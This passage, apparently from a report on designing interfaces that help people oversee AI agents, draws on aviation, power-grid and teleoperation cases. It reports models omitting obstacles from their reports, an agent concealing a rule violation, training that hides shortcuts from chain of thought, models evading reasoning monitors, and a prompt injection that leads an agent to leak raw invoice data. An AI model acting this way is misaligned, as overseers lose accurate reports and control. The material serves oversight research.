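Progress is hard to display accurately. Archibald and colleagues estimate it by dividing the agent's position in its current plan by the number of steps in that plan. An agent on the third of four steps is 75 per cent done. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, progress falls to 40 per cent. This backward movement is accurate and useful because it shows the supervisor that something failed. But the estimate ignores how long each step takes and how much damage it can do.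 If "Delete old files" were one step out of ten, the progress bar would not move during the 50 minutes the agent spent emptying the drive.

### Mode confusion on Asiana Flight 214

Many automated systems respond differently to the same input in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. For example, an employee might think an AI agent is in a preview mode, which only lists the files it would delete, when it is actually deleting them. If both modes show the same list on the screen, the employee cannot tell from the list which mode the agent is in.

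The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes a fatal airliner accident. On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines was approaching San Francisco. The pilot at the controls wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode called flight level change speed. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the automation began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend.

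NTSB investigators found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot had earlier failed to call out the first mode change, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash. Calling out a mode change gives the other pilots a chance to check the selection and its consequences.

At 500 feet above the airport the airspeed was 137 knots, which was right for landing, but it was falling. The engines were at idle, and neither the pilots nor the automation was controlling the speed. The same number would have appeared if the autothrottle had been holding the speed. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

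The cockpit displayed the word HOLD, so the mode was observable in Kalman's sense, but the pilots did not notice it and understand what it meant. The label names a setting, and the pilot has to remember that in this setting nothing is protecting the airspeed. The board mainly blamed the pilots. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco*, it also faulted the complexity of the autothrottle and training materials that did not make clear when the system stops maintaining speed. A message such as "speed not controlled" would have stated the consequence of the mode directly, although the investigation could not show that these pilots would have noticed it.

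### The transparency model and the evidence for it

The Asiana crew lacked what psychologists call situation awareness. The standard definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what comes next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used these levels to specify what an automated agent should show. Under their model, situation-awareness-based agent transparency, the agent should show its current state, goals and plans at level 1, its reasoning at level 2 and its projections, with their uncertainty, at level 3.

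For the shared drive, a level 1 message would be "Goal: keep recent files. 8,000 deleted". Level 2 would add "I am deleting files that nobody has opened for a year". Level 3 would add a forecast, "The drive will be empty in 43 minutes". Here the forecast would reveal the error fastest, because no one who asks for a tidy drive wants an empty one. The reason given at level 2 would help the employee correct the instruction.

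Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, use a similar scheme but place goals with reasoning at level 2. They stress that transparency, a property of the system, doesn't guarantee situation awareness, a property of the person. They recommend showing more of the agent's reasoning and projections while people plan or face uncertainty, and short messages about its current state when time is critical. People who know a task well can often infer what the agent will do from its state alone. Li and colleagues derive this advice from earlier research and illustrate it with scenarios, but they did not test whether an interface that follows it helps people intervene sooner.

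Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level showed the agent's state, the second added its reasoning, and the third added its projections. In three of the eight missions, the agent's main recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants chose better as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response time rose. This is good evidence that extra information can help someone judge a proposal. However, the agent waited for a decision each time, so the experiment provides less evidence that such information helps someone catch an action already under way.

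Results on workload vary across the wider literature. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites three works in which transparency lowered workload because people got critical information more easily, four in which explanations raised it, and four that found little effect. These works measured different tasks in different ways, so the counts don't show which result is typical. They do show that more information doesn't always help people and doesn't always overload them.

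Sanneman and colleagues offer a way to think about which information is worth its cost. Let X be the full details, Z the summary that a person sees, and Y the thing the person needs to predict. The best summary maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where I(Y; Z) is the number of bits the summary retains about what matters, I(X; Z) is the number of bits of detail it contains, and β sets how heavily detail counts against it.

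Suppose that the shared drive has eight folders of equal size and that the accounts team needs everything in two of them. Here Y is whether a deleted file was needed, which amounts to 0.81 bits of information per file. Three displays compare as follows:

| What the display shows for each deletion | Detail, I(X; Z) | Useful information, I(Y; Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the folder | 3 bits | 0.81 bits |
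| "Needed" or "not needed" | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| One of two file types, equally common in every folder | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The file type gives the employee more to read without helping them judge the loss. A label of "needed" or "not needed" would be ideal, but the agent can't produce it because only the employee knows which folders the accounts team uses. The folder name is therefore the best practical choice. It takes more attention but lets the employee apply that knowledge.

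Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match human experience in two tasks, one about moving through a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. They gave participants summaries, in varying detail, of how an agent scored its options, and measured workload with a standard questionnaire. In both tasks, the amount of detail correlated with workload, and the error in the summaries correlated with how well people understood which features the agent valued. With a different measure of understanding, based on the agent's choice of actions, the correlation appeared only in the grid task. Sanneman and colleagues think the more complicated pictures in the colour task likely explain this difference. If so, a summary can contain the right information and still fail because of how it is displayed.

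### The alarm system that stopped in 2003

All of these designs assume that the display works. On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio, on the network of the power company FirstEnergy, spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left 50 million people without electricity. The official U.S.-Canadian inquiry concluded that the blackout could have been prevented (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004).

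FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that raised an alarm when equipment failed or a reading went out of range. At about 14:14 this software stopped working in a silent failure, an error that produces no warning and looks like success. An empty alarm list normally meant that nothing was wrong on the grid, but now it could also mean that the software had stopped checking.

The grid was still within its operating limits at that point, according to BTW Media's account of the official chronology. The first high-voltage line to touch a tree failed at 15:05:41, more than 51 minutes after the alarms stopped. Two more lines then failed. Operators did not know the three lines were out and took no action that might have contained the problem, the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported. The failures spread out of control about an hour after the first line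 failed.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body for grid reliability, found that the operators did not begin to suspect the alarm software until more than 90 minutes after it failed, which means after 15:44. They then had at most about 20 minutes left of the roughly one hour between the first line failure and the uncontrolled collapse, and they still had to find out what had happened. If they had known earlier that the alarms had failed, they could have looked for line failures on other screens that still worked and warned neighbouring grid operators to watch FirstEnergy's network more closely.

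The blackout had causes beyond one program. Trees had grown too close to the lines. The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* also lists, in its first group of causes, FirstEnergy's failure to routinely analyse what losing a line would do to the rest of the network. The finding in that group that matters most for interface design is that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working.

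In principle the operators could have inferred the failure from the silence. If routine alarms arrive independently at an average rate of λ a minute, the chance of receiving none for t minutes is

P(no alarms) = e^(−λt)

With an average of one alarm every three minutes, a figure chosen for illustration, 15 minutes of silence would occur by chance only 0.7 per cent of the time. But people are busy and seldom notice when something fails to happen, and a machine can detect this more reliably. The alarm software can send a short "still running" signal, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds to a separate device that sounds an alert when three signals in a row fail to arrive. The operators would then learn of the failure in about half a minute instead of an hour and a half. If one signal in a hundred were lost at random, the device would give a false alert about once every four months.

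The device has to be separate, because a crashed computer cannot send its own warning. A heartbeat also shows only that the program is running. A broken connection can still keep alarms from reaching it, so operators need test alarms that travel the whole route from the sensor to the screen. A frozen reading on a display looks just like a steady one, so each figure should show its age and change its appearance when updates stop. On the shared drive, an empty panel of deletions should mean that the agent has deleted nothing, and a broken log should look different.

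### Whether a system's account of itself is true

The alarm software in Ohio produced no information. An AI agent can fail in a way that is harder to spot, by writing a fluent report that leaves out what went wrong. Much of what users know about an agent comes from the agent itself, which writes a message when it finishes and may also show its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Both are self-reports, even when they appear in a trace, the record of steps, reasons and results that an agent shows its user.

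OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Good conduct and good reporting therefore have to be measured separately. An agent asked to tidy a drive according to a company's retention policy might be unable to find the policy, guess which files to delete, and report that the drive is tidy. The report would be true, but it would give the employee no reason to check the deletions within ten minutes.

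Written reasoning sometimes reveals what a final message leaves out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent identified a clear rule in its instructions and a way to comply by declining the task. It broke the rule anyway, and its message to the user concealed this. The write-up interprets the behaviour as deliberate, which is hard to establish from a single set-up. Either way, the reasoning showed a violation that a user could not have learned about from the message alone.

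Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so someone reading the reasoning would have missed a larger share of them. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

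What this means for a supervisor depends on how common shortcuts are. If a model takes a shortcut in a fraction p of its tasks and leaves a share u of those unmentioned, then among tasks whose reasoning looks clean, the fraction with a hidden shortcut is

pu / (1 − p + pu)

Suppose p is 10 per cent in both cases. If u is 11.2 per cent, 1.2 per cent of the clean-looking tasks contain a hidden shortcut. If u is 36.4 per cent, 3.9 per cent do. In the second case, the supervisor would see fewer admissions and become more confident, even though each clean-looking task would deserve less trust.

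Companies have made this kind of mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to the signal that rewards or penalises it in training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Such exposure may make a model's reasoning less candid, but the 8 per cent figure does not measure how much the models' reasoning changed.

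Training that penalises only a model's final output may still change what the model writes in its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports experiments with this kind of training. In one, the model had to submit an answer to a checking program and could read that program's code, which contained the correct answer. Early in training, the reasoning openly mentioned the code. Later, the model worked on the problem again without mentioning the code, so the penalty on the output had also affected the reasoning. The tasks were small and artificial, so the experiments show that this effect can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

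Current models still reveal a good deal in their written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Google's safety report, concludes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive, though this lowers its performance on hard tasks. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security restrictions, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Signs of a problem in a model's written reasoning are therefore useful evidence, but their absence is much weaker evidence that no problem exists.

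An independent record comes from something other than the agent. The drive's own software can log each deletion as it carries it out, and a fresh count of the files can confirm the total. Each source of information has different gaps:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | A short account of the result, in terms the user understands | Obstacles, broken rules and guesses that the agent left out |
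| The agent's written reasoning | Intentions and doubts, sometimes before the agent acts | Reasons that had no effect on the action, or real ones that the agent did not write down |
| A log kept by the drive | Which files the agent tried to open, move or delete, and when | Why it did so, and whether anyone needed the files |
| A fresh count of the drive's contents | What is really there now | Who or what caused a change |

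A log would reveal the kind of omission OpenAI measured, because an attempt to open a missing file leaves an error in it. It would also show the employee when each file was deleted, and so how long it can still be restored. In the calculation above, if checking the log caught nine in ten of the unmentioned shortcuts, the share of hidden shortcuts among tasks that passed both checks would fall from 3.9 to 0.4 per cent.

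An agent with permission to delete everything on the drive could delete a log stored there, deliberately or while tidying up, so the log should be kept somewhere the agent can't write. Logs are also long, and people may not read them well, as a later section discusses. A program could first compare each claim in the agent's message with the log and show the employee only the differences. If the agent reports that it archived 8,000 files and the log contains 8,000 deletions, the employee needs to see the claim and the deletions side by side while the files can still be restored.

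## Forecasts of what happens with and without intervention

An accurate log shows the employee what the agent has done so far. To decide whether to halt the agent, the employee also needs to know how much damage is still to come and how much of it a command would prevent. A projected counterfactual estimates both by comparing a forecast of what would happen if the person took a particular action with a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing.

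A plain forecast such as "The drive will be empty in 43 minutes" may alarm the employee, but it doesn't show whether any command would help. A projected counterfactual compares the results of acting and not acting: "Halt and restore now and you lose nothing; do nothing and you lose all 60,000 files." Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people can intervene only if they can tell where an intervention is possible and what effect it will have. Herrmann also counts what-if questions as a form of intervention. For example, a plant operator who doubts a warning about a failing pump might raise the alarm threshold, then check whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared.

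### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual explanation, such as "If someone had opened this file last year, the agent would have kept it", concerns a decision already made. It helps the employee write a better instruction, but it doesn't help them decide what to do now.

Explaining a failure and preventing one may also take different skills. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models as supervisors of other AI agents in a simulated retailer's back office. In one test, the supervisor saw a whole failed run and proposed one replacement action. In the other, it watched a run step by step and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. No people took part, so the result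 is only a reason to test the two skills separately in human supervisors.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses "counterfactual" differently. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes his arrangement, in which a machine predicts what a person would have told it to do and acts on that prediction. It consults a real person only on a tiny random sample of decisions, perhaps 0.001 per cent. Nobody waits for the answer, so the person can think for hours about a choice the machine made in seconds. At that rate, an agent emptying the shared drive would consult the employee 0.6 times on average, and more likely than not it would never ask. Christiano's machine forecasts a person's opinion for its own use, while a projected counterfactual gives a person a forecast of consequences. His arrangement might prevent harm if the predictions were good, but the employee would get no warning when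 they were wrong.

### How the benefit shrinks with delay

Let L₀ be the expected loss if nobody acts, and L(u, t) the expected loss if action u takes effect at time t. The benefit of the action is

B(u, t) = L₀ − L(u, t)

Suppose that losses become permanent at a rate r(x) at time x, and that the action saves everything not yet permanently lost. The benefit is then the sum of all losses still to come:

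B(u, t) = ∫ₜ^∞ r(x) dx, so dB/dt = −r(t)

Since r is never negative, the benefit can stay level or shrink as t grows, but it can't increase.

On the shared drive, r is zero for the first ten minutes because every deleted file is still restorable. It then stays at 1,200 files a minute until minute 60, when the last deletion becomes permanent. If the command to halt and restore takes effect by minute 10, the employee loses nothing. Each minute of delay after that adds 1,200 files to the permanent loss, which reaches 12,000 files at minute 20 and all 60,000 at minute 60.

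In practice the person may be unsure what is wrong and which action is best. For such cases, *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013; first presented in 1997) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action after a delay, averaged over the possible states of the system. The paper describes several typical patterns. In an urgent situation, the cost rises steadily with delay. With a deadline, the loss from delay is small until a certain moment and then large. The deadline may itself be uncertain, for example if the employee doesn't know how long the drive keeps deleted files. The shared drive combines a ten-minute grace period with a steady loss afterwards.

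Horvitz and Seiver also point out that the consequences of delay depend on what the system does in the meantime. A forecast of what happens "if you do nothing" is different when the agent keeps deleting than when it has paused for approval, so a display has to specify which one it assumes.

Waiting is sometimes better. Halting an agent halfway through moving a folder could leave the files split between two places, so a few seconds' patience might avoid a mess. Waiting can also bring information. Suppose the employee thinks the agent is wrong with probability p, and that halting it and restoring the files would waste an amount of work c if it was right. Acting is worthwhile when pB(t) is greater than (1 − p)c, or

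p > c / (c + B(t))

If the wasted work is as bad as losing 600 files, a command that takes effect by minute 10 is worth giving at any suspicion above 1 per cent. At minute 55 only 6,000 files can still be saved, so the threshold rises to 9 per cent, and at minute 59 it is 33 per cent. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) also describes how the probability needed to justify an action rises as delay reduces the action's value. The case for acting on a faint suspicion is therefore strongest at the start, though people may be inclined to wait until they are sure.

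Canale and Soulis estimate this kind of benefit directly. They restore the simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, substitute the supervisor's action, and run the agent from there five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract the success rate of five runs with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes recovers by itself. Late interventions were worth less, at least in this setting. When they forced a strong model to intervene only at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

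### When each option expires

A command has to be given before it is needed, so its deadline comes earlier than the deadline for its effect:

last moment to choose = last moment the effect is useful − time the command takes to work

Suppose it is minute 4 on the shared drive. Halting the agent takes one minute, whether or not the employee also restores files. The employee can also ask an administrator to keep deleted files for a day instead of ten minutes, which takes five minutes to arrange.

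| Option | Permanent loss if chosen now | Last moment for that result | Useless from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60,000 files | – | – |
| Keep deleted files for a day | None, if someone restores them within the day | Minute 5 | Minute 55 |
| Halt and restore | None | Minute 9 | Minute 59 |
| Halt without restoring | 6,000 files | Now | Minute 49 |

A display with only "Stop" and "Restore" buttons hides these differences because it looks the same at minute 8 as at minute 58. It should also show when each option expires and what is lost with each minute of delay. The option with the earliest deadline deserves attention even if it isn't the best one, because the employee can postpone the others. Here, a longer retention period would give the employee a day to find out which files matter.

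The same problem arises in grid control rooms, where some of the remedies that Marot and colleagues describe take hours to work. If a line is likely to overload at 18:00 and a power station needs three hours to start, the operator must start it by 15:00, though rerouting power by switching lines may still be possible minutes before the overload. An operator who first looks at 16:00 sees a grid that still appears normal, but it is already too late to start the power station in time.

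### Predictive displays for remote control

When someone on Earth drives a rover on the Moon, about three seconds pass between a command and the picture that shows its effect. A predictive display shows a forecast during the delay. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a version that sends each command to both the remote machine and a computer model of it, and draws the model over the delayed video. The drawing moves at once, and the image of the real machine reaches the same place one round trip later. If the operator holds still for that long, the two should coincide, so any remaining gap reveals an error in the model.

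Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, built such a display for a robot arm. In a preliminary experiment with a simple tapping task, the display significantly improved performance while the arm moved freely. A single flat view did not seem to be enough for general three-dimensional work.

In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues had 12 students drive a real rover through obstacle courses with a three-second delay. One display cropped and reshaped the delayed picture to approximate the rover's current view. The other left the delayed picture unchanged and drew a green outline where the rover should be now. Both made driving significantly faster and closed at least half the gap between median times with and without the delay. Neither significantly improved how well the drivers kept clear of obstacles. The models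 behind the displays assumed flat ground, which is rare on the Moon, but errors could not build up because each forecast started from the latest picture.

These displays help most when the delay is long enough to cause problems. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Brudnak in which a half-second delay cut driving speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the path by 148 per cent. With a predictive display, speed rose by 29 per cent and deviation fell by 35 per cent from these delayed levels. The drivers therefore regained about 90 per cent of their normal speed, but still strayed about 60 per cent further from the path than they did without delay.

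In their own experiment, Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated city route. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds did not significantly harm their driving, and a predictive display brought no measurable benefit. The delays may have been too short to impair driving, since *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The threshold probably depends on the task, because another experiment that Musicant and colleagues cite found that a predictive display improved steering at delays of 70 to 150 milliseconds.

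The technique also works outside driving. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people performed remote scans with the help of a preview image. Their effort and completion times with a half-second delay did not differ significantly from those without delay. The study was too small to show that the preview completely removed the effect of the delay.

Most of these displays forecast the effect of a command the operator has already sent. A true projected counterfactual must let the operator move the model without moving the machine, look at the result, and then decide whether to send the command. An AI agent could offer the same kind of preview by first running a planned deletion on a copy of the file list.

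### Contingency analysis in power grids

Grid operators routinely forecast what would happen if a component were lost. In contingency analysis, a computer starts with a model of the grid's present state, removes one line, transformer or generator, and recalculates the flows. It lists any limits that the remaining equipment would exceed, then puts the component back and removes the next. The aim is to satisfy the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid with N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. According to *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025), the analysis flags the critical losses so that operators can change generation or reconfigure the network.

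For example, suppose three identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, and together carry 210. Each carries 70, so a display of the present state shows nothing wrong. If one line failed, the other two would carry 105 each and be overloaded. Operators can prevent that overload by reducing the total flow to 200 megawatts or less while all three lines are still working.

Control rooms usually show the results as ranked lists of exceeded limits or safety margins, without probabilities, according to *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026). These lists are quick to read and match established reliability rules, but they can seem more precise than they are, because a conventional fault simulation follows a single course of events and shows little about what would happen if the fault lasted slightly longer.

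Forecasts that consider one failure at a time leave out combinations of failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) explains that operators have corrective actions in place for a single loss, but a second loss often occurs before they can react to the first. The sequence of line failures in the 2003 blackout shows how serious successive losses can be.

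Contingency analysis covers what might happen on the grid, but operators still have to work out how to respond. Marot and colleagues describe operators searching for remedies largely by hand and checking them in a simulator, using forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. Because the tools examine each moment separately, operators have to foresee for themselves whether a remedy that works now will remove a better option later.

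The method would suit AI agents too. Before the agent starts on the shared drive, a program could calculate how many files would be lost if each folder the agent has permission to delete were deleted, and how long those files would stay restorable, then rank the folders. If a folder of invoices ranked highest, the employee could withdraw the permission before any files were lost.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

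In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (November 2026) argue that an approval prompt showing only an agent's next step is often not enough for a person to foresee what will happen if they agree. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks harmless. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would reveal the raw data.

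Their Cumulative Consent Ledger connects the request to the earlier steps. A monitor records the agent's actual tool calls, ignoring the agent's own description of them, and tracks which files it made from which. From this record S and a proposed action a, it works out a projected effect, Φ(S, a). In the example, the effect is that a file built from raw invoice rows goes to the auditor. The monitor compares this effect with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

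- Unknown, if the record is too incomplete to trace what the action involves.
- Violation, if the record is complete and the projected effect breaks the policy.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

The separate "unknown" verdict prevents missing evidence from being mistaken for safety. In the user study, however, the interface showed no verdict, and reviewers had to judge whether the combined effect was acceptable. The interface quoted their original restriction, listed the exact tool, file and recipient, and stated the combined effect just above the decision buttons, with links to the events that supported it.

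Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each volunteer one of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | What it adds | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The full details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
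| Full log | The original restriction and all events in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence, as the ledger does, was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 39 out of 120 to 29. After adjustment for differences in the tasks, the drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger probably helps, but the study can't rule out that it makes no difference. People also decided faster with the ledger than with the log.

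The ledger did not help when a violation depended on how several steps were connected. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. These cases are few, but they are the kind a person would find hardest to work out alone.

Half the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most people would see at work. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the ledger, they would stop about eight violations and refuse about 140 safe requests. Approval fatigue would probably change both figures.

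The interface also depends on the monitor. In a separate test without people, the monitor correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When software blocked every action with a "violation" or "unknown" verdict, the number of runs in which one agent caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Forecasts of consequences also depend on the record of what has already happened. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor flagged 69 with its full record, 51 when parts of the event record were missing, and 16 when it kept no cumulative state.

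### SafetyDrift and the approach of a violation

The ledger examines one action at a time. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tries to predict a violation several steps before it occurs. It sorts an agent's situation into five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated) based on how sensitive the data the agent has read is, how powerful its tools are, and whether its actions can be undone. The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

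If P is the table of chances for one step, the chance that an agent at level i reaches a violation within h steps is

[Pʰ] in row i, column "violated"

An agent at the mild level has a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step, a 74 per cent chance of staying at mild, and a 13 per cent chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7 per cent a step. The chance of a violation within two steps is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 per cent. Within five steps it is 46 per cent.

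Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of an AI agent on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 of the runs to estimate the agent's chance of a violation within five steps, and kept the other 72 for testing. In research and communication work, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5 per cent from any level. They call a state a "point of no return" if the chance exceeds 85 per cent. The term is misleading for a supervisor, because the violation is likely only if nobody intervenes, and a pause can still prevent it until it happens.

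On the 72 test runs, a monitor using this model caught 94.7 per cent of violations and falsely flagged 11.8 per cent of safe runs. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps ahead. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 37 seconds, which is enough for software to pause the agent but not for an employee who needs several minutes to respond.

The detection rate doesn't show that following the agent's steps improves detection, although following them may help with the timing. All the communication runs and 80 per cent of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3 or 4 per cent of the rest. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97 per cent of the violations in the full set and falsely flagged 12 per cent of the safe runs. Some of the violations may also not have been real, because the labels record that an agent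 sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it had removed the data first.

SafetyDrift also forecasts only what happens if no one intervenes. To turn this forecast into a projected counterfactual, researchers would have to collect runs in which someone intervened and estimate a second table of probabilities for each kind of intervention.

### How far to trust a forecast

Forecasts generally become less reliable the further ahead they reach. If the measured rate of deletion could be wrong by 10 per cent, the forecast number of deleted files is uncertain by 120 after one minute and by 4,800 after 40. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five AI video models that predicted the next half-second of a simulated drive, and the error of several models grew from frame to frame. In one case it fell, apparently because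 the picture was drifting towards a generic scene that had little to do with the road ahead. The most accurate model took about 25 seconds to predict the half-second. Khalil and Kwon had not adapted the models to the task or optimised them for speed, so better results are likely to be possible.

Some parts of a forecast stay accurate however far ahead the employee looks. The ten-minute limit on restoring files, for example, is a fixed rule of the drive. A display can therefore state such deadlines exactly and give ranges for quantities that depend on the agent's behaviour.

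A more serious problem arises when the supervised agent makes the forecast. An agent that has misunderstood "tidy" would predict that continuing will remove clutter and that stopping will leave the job unfinished, so its forecast would contain the mistake the employee needs to discover. A separate program can avoid this by multiplying the removal rate in the drive's log by the time remaining. It can't identify which files matter, but it can show that all 60,000 are about to be removed. It should also use the measured effect of a stop command, since the agent may take longer to stop than its designers intended.

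More forecasts also take longer to read. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first published in 1995) describes how a system called Vista handled this problem for engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines at NASA's Mission Control Center. Vista listed possible faults by likelihood and possible actions by expected value, and used the expected loss from delay to decide which faults engineers should review first. Horvitz and Barry propose adding a piece of information only if it improves the decision by more than the delay harms it. On the shared drive, an extra forecast that takes 30 seconds to read loses no files if the employee can still act before minute 10. After that, the delay loses 600 files, so the forecast is worth showing only if it saves more than 600 on average. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic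 about Vista, but give no measurements of whether it led to better or faster decisions.

A clear forecast can also lead people to stop checking. Marot and colleagues warn that grid operators who come to rely on persuasive recommendations could gradually lose the expertise they need when the system fails. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in the ledger, since a confident but incorrect summary could lead a reviewer to approve the kind of action the summary was meant to expose. Links to the evidence make checking easier, but they don't ensure that anyone checks. Hossain and colleagues' study gave people only correct summaries, so it could not measure this risk. They propose an experiment in which some summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete, to see how often reviewers notice.

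## Whether people notice what the display shows

To act on a sign of trouble on the screen, a person has to look at it and understand it. Suppose the log on the shared drive shows the line "Deleted: invoice_0412.pdf". The employee may have another window open and never see the line. They may have the log open but watch only the running total. Or they may read the file name without realising that the accounts team still needs the invoice. The log is accurate in all three cases, but a different remedy would help in each. A sound might bring the employee back to the log, larger type might draw their eye to the file name, and a note such as "Accounts opened this file last week" would help them understand what the deletion means.

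Researchers who study automated aids describe a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people look at information that contradicts the automation but fail to take it in.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been watching an automatic system often handle its failure worse than people who have been doing the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. When a system keeps working, people check it less. They also lose the understanding and skill they would need to take over, as Bainbridge warned.

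*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less when it is reliable. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine detected and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

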